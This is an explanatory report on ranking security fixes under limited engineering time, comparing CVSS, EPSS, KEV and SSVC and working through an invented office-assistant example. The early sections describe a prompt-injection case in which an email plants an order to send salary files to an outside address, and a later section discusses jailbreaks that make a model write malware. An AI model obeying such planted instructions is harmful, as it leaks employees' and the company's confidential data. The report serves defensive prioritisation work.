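# Which AI safety weakness to fix first when engineering time is limited

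## What is being ranked, and why can a team not fix everything?

Remediation prioritisation means choosing the order in which to repair a system's known weaknesses when there is not enough time or staff to repair them all. It has long been a concern in software security, where a large organisation may have thousands of open flaws at once. Reliability engineers study the similar problem of how to spend a fixed budget on making a plant or an aircraft less likely to fail. Companies that use AI systems also have to prioritise repairs, but many of the safeguards around an AI model stop an attack only some of the time, so a repair often makes harm less likely without ruling it out.

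### The terms, in one deployment

An office assistant built on a language model can read an employee's email and the company's shared documents, open files and send messages. Suppose an outsider sends the employee an email that includes, among ordinary text, an order to collect the salary files and send them to an outside address. The assistant processes the order along with the rest of the email and may carry it out. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system will follow them.

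The assistant's openness to such text is a weakness, meaning a flaw or gap in a system or its safeguards that an attacker or an accident can turn into harm. Its access to salary files that it does not need is another. A control is any safeguard that makes harm less likely or smaller, such as a filter on incoming mail, a limit on which files the assistant can open, or a monitor on what it sends. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from the security firm Mandiant, recommends two layers of control around AI agents. The outer layer consists of fixed rules that act as chokepoints. The inner layer is a separate "guard" model meant to recognise planted instructions. A guard model will miss some of them, so it is a partial control, meaning one that lowers the chance that an attack step succeeds, but not to zero. Fixed rules are also partial wherever they leave a route uncovered.

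A fix, or remediation, is engineering work that removes or reduces a weakness. It may add or strengthen a control, or take away a permission. This report measures that work in engineer-weeks (one engineer working for one week).

No single weakness in the assistant is enough for a leak. The email has to get past the filter, and the assistant has to be able to open the files and send them out. An attack path is a set of steps that together are enough to cause the harm. Most systems have several attack paths, which often share steps. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the team has made its chosen fixes. Severity is how bad it would be if someone exploited one weakness, judged on its own and without regard to the effort needed to fix it. Most published scores rate individual weaknesses in this way, but an engineering team has to schedule fixes.

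### Discovery has become cheap

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use a model named Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from that May, states that the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after one month. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

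Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of what happens to the findings. As of 2 November 2026, the count included 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, more than half of them without that outside review, and maintainers had patched 629.

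About two months earlier, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings in the same programme's records (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of these, 2,096 had reached a maintainer and still awaited a confirmed fix, and 202 had a fix according to Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Between then and the later count, the dashboard figures show that the programme added 11,813 candidates while maintainers added 208 patches, or more than fifty candidates per patch.

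That ratio overstates the gap somewhat. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, in which a person decides whether a finding is real and how urgent it is. Some candidates are false and some repeat others; Anthropic lowered three of its November totals after finding many duplicates among the reports it had already sent. Patches also lag, since the usual disclosure window runs to 90 days. Comparing 629 patches with 5,087 reports largely avoids the problem of false and duplicate candidates, and the ratio is still about one in eight.

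Much of the work piles up at triage. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and a team cannot safely skip it by trusting the severity labels that come with the findings. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the same excess of reports for the closure of bug-report programmes such as the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

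Teams fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own software.

A company that deploys somebody else's AI model is usually in the opposite position. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* draws on security tests at more than 2,700 organisations. It rates 32% of findings in AI applications as high-risk, against 12% across all applications. Organisations had fixed only 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of application. Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes this mostly to faults inside the models, which customers often cannot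 repair themselves. Cobalt sells such tests and recommends more of them, but the explanation is plausible. The deploying team is therefore largely left to rank work around the model: filters, permissions, and limits on where data can go.

### What happens to the backlog

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats the problem as a queue. Findings arrive as work, and a team with finite capacity serves them. Let U be the number of flaws in a system that nobody has found yet. In each period people and tools find a share λ of them, and a fraction θ of what they find is real and worth acting on. AI multiplies the rate of discovery by a factor k. Work then arrives at the rate

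a = θ × k × λ × U

and the team can close at most μ findings per period. Whenever a exceeds μ, the backlog grows by the difference. The largest acceleration that the team can absorb is therefore

critical k = μ / (θ × λ × U).

A team that receives 20 actionable findings a month and can fix 30 has a critical k of 1.5. With the tenfold rise that some Glasswing partners described, it would receive 200 in the first month.

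The surge in findings eventually subsides, because faster discovery leaves fewer hidden flaws to find. Each release, software update and configuration change adds new ones, and in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than developers introduce them, whatever k is. Faghani therefore separates a temporary shock from a permanent floor of new work. The shock can still be long. Suppose that the team above has 1,000 hidden flaws, that 20 new ones appear each month, and that discovery jumps from 2% of the hidden flaws a month to 20%, with every find worth acting on. Arrivals in the team's queue start at 200 a month and fall back towards 20. The backlog peaks at a little over 700 early in the second year. Once arrivals have settled, the team has only ten fixes a month to spare, so it needs more than seven years from the jump in discovery to clear the backlog. With capacity for 60 fixes a month,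 it would need less than two.

Overload also spoils the order in which a team works. Faghani sets triage quality at 1 while findings stay within what the team can sort, and lets it fall as

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

once the load L, arrivals divided by sorting capacity, rises above 1. The constant γ sets how sensitive the team is to overload. With γ at 1, a team facing three times the findings it can sort works at a third of its normal quality, and the model triples its exposure, because dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faghani chose this formula for simplicity and did not fit it to data. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size.

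The paper's simulations, which cover 260 linked systems with made-up parameters, deserve similar caution. In a network built around hubs, at k = 8, doubling the fixing capacity reduced the importance-weighted index of compromise to 0.66. Weakening the links by 60% reduced it only to 0.83, and doing both reduced it to 0.62. These results point away from the abstract's claim that segmentation, the placing of barriers between systems, may limit the spread of an attack in such networks better than faster fixing does. The threshold for k does not depend on the simulations, since it needs only a count of what comes in and what goes out.

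### How much organisations close

Faghani's model gives each team a fixed ceiling, but the longest-running data on real teams look different. Kenna Security (2019), a vendor of vulnerability-management software, worked with the research firm Cyentia Institute to study more than 300 organisations. A typical organisation, whether small or large, closed about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and organisations with ten times as many open vulnerabilities closed roughly ten times as many. Half of the organisations were falling behind on new high-risk vulnerabilities, and 17% were keeping pace.

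If one organisation behaved over time as these organisations did when compared with each other, a surge of findings would not make its backlog grow without limit. A team that closes a tenth of its open flaws every month ends up with a backlog of about ten months' arrivals, so ten times the arrivals would mean ten times the backlog. But a firm with ten times as many flaws usually has a larger staff, and the comparison is no reason to expect one firm's staff to grow tenfold because its scanner has improved.

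Later studies give much the same rate. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* put the median organisation at about 15% a month. The institute's *2026 State of Software Security*, an analysis of 1.6 million applications, puts the rate at around 10%, which is too slow to stop backlogs from growing. It also finds severe and highly exploitable flaws more than a year old at 60% of organisations. The lower figure is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier series tracks vulnerabilities across a firm's machines and the newer one tracks flaws in application code.

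The security company Qualys supplied records to Verizon's annual study of data breaches that show change over time. The records cover flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, and they count instances, so one flaw on a thousand machines counts a thousand times. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open four weeks after listing rose from 31 million to 184 million, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Abbasi concludes that manual fixing has hit a structural limit and recommends the kind of automation that Qualys sells.

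The same numbers support a milder reading. The share of instances still open after four weeks fell from about 45% at the start of the period to 35% at the end, so organisations closed roughly nine times as many in that time as they had four years before. Closures grew faster than the total over the whole period, although the share still open rose from 27% to 35% in the last year. Because the total grew so much, the number still open was also six times as high. Some of the growth in closures may have taken little extra work, since one patch sent to every laptop closes thousands of instances at once. Designing a new permission system for an AI assistant does not scale like that.

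According to CyberScoop, Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, from HackerOne, which runs bug-report programmes, describes teams that fix individual issues faster than before but fix a shrinking share of the total each month.

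Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't describe the typical entry in a backlog. When exploitation comes before the patch, quick patching alone is too late, and protection depends on other controls along the attack path.

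Such flaws remain a small part of the total. Open Source Security (2026), a podcast that discussed VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 with Garrity, reported that the number of published vulnerabilities had risen sharply while the number exploited was not growing from year to year. Most of what Glasswing had found was still unpublished then, so the count may still change. For now, much of a typical backlog will never hurt anyone, so choosing what to fix matters more than speed. In the simulation in the eighth volume of Cyentia Institute's series, which used data from 500 firms, choosing well also worked better than fixing more, and doing both reduced exploitability 29 times as effectively as patching at random.

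### An example with five possible fixes

The rules for choosing are easiest to compare on one small case, so we use the office assistant from above, with invented numbers. The harm is a leak of confidential data during one attack campaign. An attacker can cause it in two ways. The first is to plant an instruction in an email or in the company's shared knowledge base, which holds the documents the assistant consults. The assistant must then read confidential files and send them out. The second way does not depend on what the assistant reads. The attacker steals the login of an operator, one of the staff who run the system, and exports the data in bulk from the operators' console.

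| Step | What has to happen | Chance now | Possible fix | Chance after the fix | Cost in engineer-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | A planted instruction passes the email filter | 0.5 | Better email filter | 0.1 | 3 |
| K | An attacker plants an instruction in the knowledge base | 0.2 | Knowledge-base checks | 0.02 | 2 |
| R | The assistant can read confidential files | 0.8 | File separation | 0.4 | 4 |
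| E | The assistant can send data to an unapproved address | 0.9 | Allow-list for outbound messages | 0.1 | 6 |
| C | An attacker steals an operator's credential | 0.05 | Hardware keys for operators | 0.005 | 1 |
| L | Nothing blocks bulk export from the console | 0.8 | None on offer | 0.8 | – |

An allow-list is a list of approved addresses, and all others are refused. A hardware key is a small device that an operator must have in hand to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. Each fix on the list reduces its step but does not bring it to zero.

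There are three attack paths: F, R and E; K, R and E; and C and L. In logical form,

Harm = ((F or K) and R and E) or (C and L).

The steps count as independent, so the success of one does not change the chance of another. The chance that at least one planted instruction gets in is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Multiplying this by the chances of R and E gives the chance of a leak through the assistant, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. The chance of a leak through the console is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The chance of at least one of these leaks is 1 − (0.568 × 0.96), or about 0.455.

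When each weakness is rated on its own, the credential weakness is "critical" because a thief who logs in as an operator can use the whole console. The others rate lower. All five fixes together would take 16 engineer-weeks, so a team needs to rank them only if it has less time than that.

Four rules compete to set the order when it has less:

- **Severity.** Fix the weakness with the worst rating first. Rocky Giglio, the head of the firm Cloud Security Pros, objects that this leaves behind a backlog of lesser bugs that attackers can now use AI to chain together, as Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, reports.
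- **Marginal risk reduction.** Make the fix that takes the most off the chance or expected size of the harm, given the fixes already in place.
- **Path-breaking.** Choose a set of fixes that together block every attack path, however modest each looks alone.
- **Cost.** Divide the risk that each fix removes by the engineer-weeks it takes, and start with the best return.

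## What do standard severity scores say about what to fix first?

Most teams start from severity because someone else has already rated it. A newly reported flaw in published software normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, and vendors, agencies and researchers attach their ratings to that identifier. Four public tools are widely used, and they serve different purposes.

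| Instrument | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad would it be if someone exploited this flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | How likely is exploitation activity in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily |
| KEV | Have attackers already exploited it? | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC | What should this organisation do about it? | One of four actions |

### CVSS: from a flaw to a number

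FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its current versions call a score below 4 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. In version 3, the scorer picks a value for each of eight "base" metrics, and every value has a fixed weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. Four of the metrics describe how easy the flaw is to exploit:

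Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Three more describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The eighth metric, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the component that has the flaw. If it cannot, the base score is exploitability plus impact, rounded up to the next tenth and capped at 10. If it can, the calculation uses a different impact formula and multiplies the sum by 1.08, which usually raises the score.

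CVE-2025-42884 is a flaw in an SAP web portal that lets an attacker read or alter some information. If the attacker can reach it over the network (weight 0.85), the attack is not complex (0.77), and it needs neither an account (0.85) nor any action by a user (0.85), exploitability is 3.89. Limited damage to confidentiality and integrity (0.22 each) and none to availability gives an impact of 2.51. The sum is 6.40, which rounds up to 6.5, the flaw's published score and a "medium". If a user had to click something first, the user-interaction weight would fall to 0.62 and the score to 5.4. If the attacker could instead take over the portal completely (0.56 on all three kinds of damage), the score would be 9.8.

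FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that version 4 replaces this formula with a ranking of groups of metric combinations, which FIRST built from experts' comparisons. The inputs remain much the same.

The calculation doesn't include whether anyone is attacking the portal or what the portal connects to. CVSS has optional metrics for both, but people who use the scores rarely see them. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which supplies only base metrics, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. When a vendor withholds the details of a flaw, NVD analysts assume the worst, and a flaw with no details at all gets a 10.0. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, version 4 also defaults to the most severe values for threat and environment until somebody changes them. The scores a team downloads therefore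 tend to run high.

NIST states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, quotes a warning from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, against using CVSS alone to assess risk.

### EPSS and KEV: evidence about attackers

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that exploitation activity against a flaw will be observed within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model produces the estimate from data such as the flaw's age, the product's vendor, online mentions, and whether exploit code is public. The forecast covers attacks anywhere in the world and doesn't account for a particular firm's defences or the damage an attack would do there.

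Thirty days is a short horizon for a fix that may last for years. Hellsten and colleagues stretched the forecast to a year with the formula

one-year probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

where p is the 30-day score. For 113 flaws in a power-grid network, the median rose from 0.03 to 0.35. The formula assumes that the score stays constant all year, which real scores do not. Even so, a team that plans to leave a "3%" flaw open until next winter should not treat 3% as its chance of trouble.

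The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited, contains no forecasts. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes four additions on 20 November 2026, which federal agencies had three days to deal with. Three had CVSS scores of 9.8. The fourth, the SAP flaw, scored 6.5, so a team that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left it open.

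A KEV listing is strong evidence of exploitation, but the list is short. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,226 entries, using data up to December 2024. The developers of EPSS record exploitation activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. The two counts use different standards of evidence, but a flaw's absence from KEV is still weak evidence that it is safe.

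### SSVC: from a flaw to an action

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 as an alternative to numerical scores. It is a decision tree. In CISA's version the analyst answers four questions:

- **Exploitation.** Is there active exploitation, a public proof of concept, or neither?
- **Technical impact.** Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the component?
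- **Automatable.** Could an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
- **Mission and well-being.** How essential is the affected system to the organisation's work, and how badly could its failure hurt people? The combined answer is low, medium or high.

Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than normal. "Act" means involving the organisation's leadership and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

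The tree's last question, about mission and well-being, can decide the outcome. Koscinski and colleagues ran the tree on 13 Microsoft flaws that were already in KEV. With mission and well-being set to low, five were rated Track and eight Attend. With it set to high, all 13 were rated Act. The researchers count this against SSVC, because the result depended heavily on one setting even though all the flaws were under attack. But the tree's designers intended the setting to matter this much. A flaw that attackers are using can reasonably wait if it is on a machine whose loss would barely matter.

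These scoring systems can be used together. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro*, part of the SSVC documentation, recommends EPSS as one possible input when an analyst judges the risk of exploitation.

### Coverage and efficiency

To compare rules for choosing what to fix, the creators of EPSS borrowed two measures from information retrieval, where they are called precision and recall. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, define them as follows:

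efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selected ÷ all flaws that the rule selected

coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selected ÷ all exploited flaws

A rule that selects every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that a rule selects.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, a March 2025 post by Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, applied these measures to about 239,000 scored CVEs and the exploitation that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

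| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | about 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to similar coverage | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

A team following the CVSS rule would have to fix about 121,000 flaws, compared with about 14,000 under the EPSS rule, and either list would include about 7,000 that attackers used that month. The CVSS rule's efficiency, meaning the share of selected flaws that attackers used, has hardly changed since 2019, when Roytman and Jacobs put it at 5–7%.

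Still, CVSS does better than chance. The CVSS rule covers three-quarters of the exploited flaws, while a team that picked half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk* similarly argues that the useful question is how strongly CVSS correlates with risk, and its answer is "a little".

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that EPSS version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a ranking test, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company did not publish coverage and efficiency for version 5 with that announcement, so the version 4 row is still the one to compare with CVSS. A team that upgrades should also recheck its threshold. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post on the trade-off between effort and coverage, shows that the move to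 version 4 changed how much work a given threshold produces.

The developer ran these tests itself, on exploitation data that it collects. The tests also count every flaw as one unit of work and one unit of harm, so a firewall update that takes an afternoon adds as much to "effort" as a redesign that takes three months.

### How far the systems disagree

Koscinski and colleagues compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed on its monthly "Patch Tuesdays" from April to July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a neural-network research tool, not Microsoft's index of the same name. The researchers sorted the scores into bins and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems.

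That figure overstates the disagreement. The researchers used four bins for comparisons with SSVC and ten equal bins for the rest. Nearly all EPSS scores fall in the lowest tenth of the scale, while CVSS scores are mostly in the upper half, so two systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still never place one in the same bin. When the researchers compared rankings instead, they found a weak to moderate relation between CVSS and EPSS.

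Their finding that only five flaws appeared in the top-100 lists of all four scoring systems is harder to explain away. Ties also swelled the CVSS "top 20" to 198 flaws. The three highest CVSS bins held more than half of the whole set, while the three highest occupied EPSS bins held four flaws. A team with time for 30 fixes would get no usable shortlist from CVSS and a very short one from EPSS.

The researchers also tested whether EPSS gives advance warning. For each of the 1,226 flaws in KEV, they looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 19.9% reached 0.5 before their listing, and 22.4% had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

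This result doesn't necessarily contradict the developers' 75% coverage, because the two tests measure different things. A threshold of 0.5 is far stricter than the one that produced the 75%, or than the 0.1 that FIRST gives as an arbitrary example. The developers also count exploitation of any flaw in the coming month, including old ones that attackers have used for years and will probably keep using. The KEV test measures whether EPSS flagged flaws before CISA had confirmed any attack, which is harder. It may be impossible for flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, as Mandiant found they often do. EPSS is probably much better at separating the flaws that attackers regularly use from the many that nobody uses than at identifying the next new one. All the scores in the study predate versions 4 and 5.

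CVSS scored 12 of the 13 exploited flaws among the 600 at 7 or above, while EPSS scored nine of the 13 below 0.1 and had not yet scored three. This comparison makes CVSS look better than it is, because CVSS also scored most of the unexploited flaws at 7 or above.

Hellsten and colleagues made the comparison on a network instead of a list of flaws. They reconstructed the control network attacked in 2015 when hackers cut electricity to up to 225,000 customers of Ukraine's power grid, and collected 659 vulnerability records for its systems, covering 592 different CVEs. SSVC assigned the lowest action, Track, to 621 of the records and the highest, Act, to two. The researchers found complete scores under both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS for only 113. The two versions' scores for those 113 differed by 1.52 points on average and by 5.7 at most, so a change of version alone could move a flaw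 from medium to critical.

The paper overstates another gap. It reports that exploitability scores differed by 5.37 points on average between the two versions, which it calls the largest difference. But the exploitability part of the score goes up to 10 in version 2 and only to about 3.9 in version 3, so a large gap is inevitable. The two versions' exploitability rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86. The systems that draw on attack data also agreed with each other. The correlation was 0.77 between one-year EPSS and IronMiner, a proprietary threat score from Lockheed Martin, where three of the paper's authors work. SSVC generally correlated weakly with everything else, even though the researchers derived two of its four answers from CVSS metrics.

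The paper is meant to show how the choice of scoring system affects the defence of a particular grid's network. Its results are only distributions and correlations, so they don't show whether a defender of that grid would have been better off with one system than another.

### Can a team combine the scores?

On this the two studies part ways. Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging scores which measure different things may amplify noise, and advise teams to add knowledge of their own systems instead. Hellsten and colleagues favour a combination, and offer two untested formulas. One of them is

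priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

with Track counted as 2, Track* as 5, Attend as 8 and Act as 10. Under this formula the SSVC action can change the result fivefold, while EPSS can at most double it. A 9.8 flaw with an EPSS of 0.03 gets a priority of 2.0 if the action is Track and 10.1 if it is Act. Most of the ordering thus comes from four numbers that the researchers chose by hand, which they acknowledge are subjective.

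Lopes, Moura and Marinheiro (2026), in *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks*, combine KEV, EPSS and CVSS in a system that automatically isolates vulnerable devices. Their model treats a flaw as exploited if it is in KEV, if its EPSS score is at least 0.1, or if no such data exist for it. An exploited flaw is critical if its CVSS score is 7 or more and high if the score is between 4 and 7. An unexploited flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more is medium, and everything else is low. The rating then rises by one level if the device is fragile or in a sensitive part of the network.

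The model can rank a less severe flaw above a more severe one. One old flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and an EPSS score of 0.1986 is rated high, above another with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 but an EPSS score of 0.0649. The ratings are also sensitive to the EPSS threshold. If the team raises it from 0.1 to 0.2, the first flaw drops from high to low because its EPSS score is just below the new threshold.

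In the paper's main result, the model produced 19 false positives, compared with 336 for a rule based on CVSS alone, and missed no exploited flaws. The researchers tested both on flaws from 2025 with CVSS scores of 9 or more. They used 84 flaws listed in KEV as the exploited cases and drew four others at random for each, or 336 in total. The CVSS rule flagged all 420 flaws, while the model flagged 103.

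Two parts of this result follow from the test's design. Every flaw in the test had a critical CVSS score, so the CVSS rule was bound to flag all 336 unexploited ones. KEV is also both an input to the model and the standard the test uses to score it. Any flaw with a high CVSS score and a KEV listing is critical by definition, so the model could not have missed one. The paper partly acknowledges this when it notes that a rule based on confirmed exploitation alone would score perfectly and predict nothing.

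The test does measure how often the model flags a severe flaw that is not in KEV: 19 times in 336, or about 6%. But its apparent efficiency, 84 of the 103 flaws flagged, depends on using four comparison flaws per case. With 40 per case and the same false alarm rate, there would be about 190 false alarms alongside the 84 correct ones, and efficiency would fall from 82% to 31%. A fairer test of prediction would hide the KEV listings from the model and use each flaw's EPSS score from the day before CISA listed it.

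### The database behind the scores

A rule such as "fix everything at 7 or above" needs a score for every flaw. For years, the NVD's analysts aimed to give each CVE entry a score and a list of affected products, which NIST calls enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry.

The cause was the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before (NIST, 2026). NIST staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

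The Hacker News (2026) lists the three groups that now come first:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue;
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that NIST aims to enrich KEV entries within one business day. Everything else stays in the database without a scheduled analysis, although users can request one by email. NIST also moved unenriched entries from before March 2026 into that unscheduled group. It had to rank them before its analysts had scored them, so it could not use its own severity scores and instead used known exploitation and where the software runs.

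The number of new CVEs has since grown faster than forecast. FIRST had predicted about 50,000 for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin, a Cisco engineer, had predicted a little over 70,000, but the total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database for AI-driven discovery (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

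Some vulnerabilities now have no CVSS score, and teams that use a score threshold to decide what to fix have no good way to handle them. VulnCheck told The Hacker News in April that about 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025 still had no score. If a team skips these, it may miss a serious one, and if it assumes the worst, its list fills up with unknowns. Even when a score exists, it may be only the vendor's rating of its own product, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the entry, often the vendor, has supplied one.

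### The severity rule applied to the office assistant

None of the five weaknesses in the office assistant would normally have a CVE identifier, because they come from how one company has set up its system. EPSS and KEV therefore have no entry for them. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EPSS acknowledges that people have asked for scores for flaws without a CVE, but EPSS does not offer them. That leaves the team to judge severity itself, using the CVSS bands, SSVC's questions, or one of the scales that AI developers use for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

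By that judgement the credential weakness is critical and the others rate lower, so the severity rule puts hardware keys for operators first. They cut the chance of a stolen login from 0.05 to 0.005, and the chance of a leak through the console from 0.04 to 0.004. The chance of a leak through the assistant stays at 0.432. The overall chance becomes

1 − (0.568 × 0.996) ≈ 0.434,

down from 0.455. The fix works very well on its own terms, since it removes nine-tenths of the risk on its path. But there was little risk on that path to begin with. Even if credential theft became impossible, the overall chance would fall only to 0.432.

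The rule also gives little help in choosing what to fix next. If the other four weaknesses all have the same label, the team can't use the label to rank them. An analyst with 198 flaws in the CVSS top 20 has the same problem.

### What severity scores are good for

This result is weaker evidence against the severity rule than it appears, because the example treats every leak as equally harmful. A thief with an operator's login might be able to take the whole customer database, while the assistant could leak only a few files. If a leak through the console were about eleven times as harmful as one through the assistant, the console would account for more of the expected harm (0.04 × 11 = 0.44, compared with 0.432 for the assistant), and the severity rule would have picked the right path. Severity scores at least make a team consider how much harm a leak could do, which a list of probabilities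 does not.

A trained person can also assign a standard severity score in minutes from a flaw's description, without a diagram of the system or an estimate of any attacker's behaviour. The figure of 0.455, by contrast, depends on six probabilities that a real team would have to guess.

Other people can also check CVSS scores. A supplier, a customer and an auditor can all recompute the 6.5 for the SAP flaw from the same metric values, even if they would not all have chosen those values. Outsiders cannot do this with EPSS, because FIRST does not publish the model or the data behind it. Being able to check a score matters most where one organisation has to answer to another. For example, the scanning rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, require providers to use the CVSS base score as the original risk rating wherever the NVD has one, according to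 Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*.

The more serious objection is that CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but attackers combine them. FIRST states in its answers on EPSS that CVSS cannot combine the scores of several vulnerabilities. One of the 9.8 flaws that CISA listed in November 2026 was in VMware's vCenter. Trent reports that a group with suspected links to China had used it with an earlier flaw in BeyondTrust software to keep its access and steal data. The attack on Ukraine's grid had eight stages, from phishing emails to malware that wiped disks. Hellsten and colleagues note that in such networks the route an attacker can take from machine to machine often matters more than the severity of any one flaw.

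The office assistant has the same structure on a small scale, because a leak through it requires several weaknesses at once. Each weakness looks moderate when rated separately, but together they account for nearly all of the risk. A team can see this only if it has worked out how the weaknesses connect.

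## How do AI developers rate and fix the weaknesses reported to them?

People outside AI companies regularly find jailbreaks, and the developer has to decide how serious each one is and how soon to fix it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a poor guide to that decision because it scores damage to the system that has the flaw, and a jailbreak usually leaves that system undamaged. The attacker gets instructions or code, and any harm happens later and to somebody else.

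Suppose a user with an ordinary account finds a prompt that makes a model write malware. A strict scorer records no damage to the model's own system, and version 3 of CVSS gives a score of 0 to anything with no impact, however easy the attack is. A more lenient scorer counts the forbidden output as serious damage to integrity, which gives an impact of 3.60. The attack works over the network, isn't complex and needs only an account, so exploitability is 2.84, and the sum rounds up to 6.5. The lenient scorer would also give 6.5 to a prompt that extracts one trick from a security textbook and to a prompt that unlocks every kind of attack the model can help with, because CVSS has no metric for how useful the output is to an attacker or how many requests the prompt works on.

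Under its rules, Red Hat, a software company that also supplies AI models, rates a flaw in a model only if the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. It treats harmful content as a safety issue, not a vulnerability, so it does not rate a jailbreak that only produces such content.

A score for the prompt alone also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner, notes that the same jailbreak poses a completely different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on production systems by itself. The article predicts that companies will have to work out that difference themselves, and that most won't, because most never did the same for CVSS scores.

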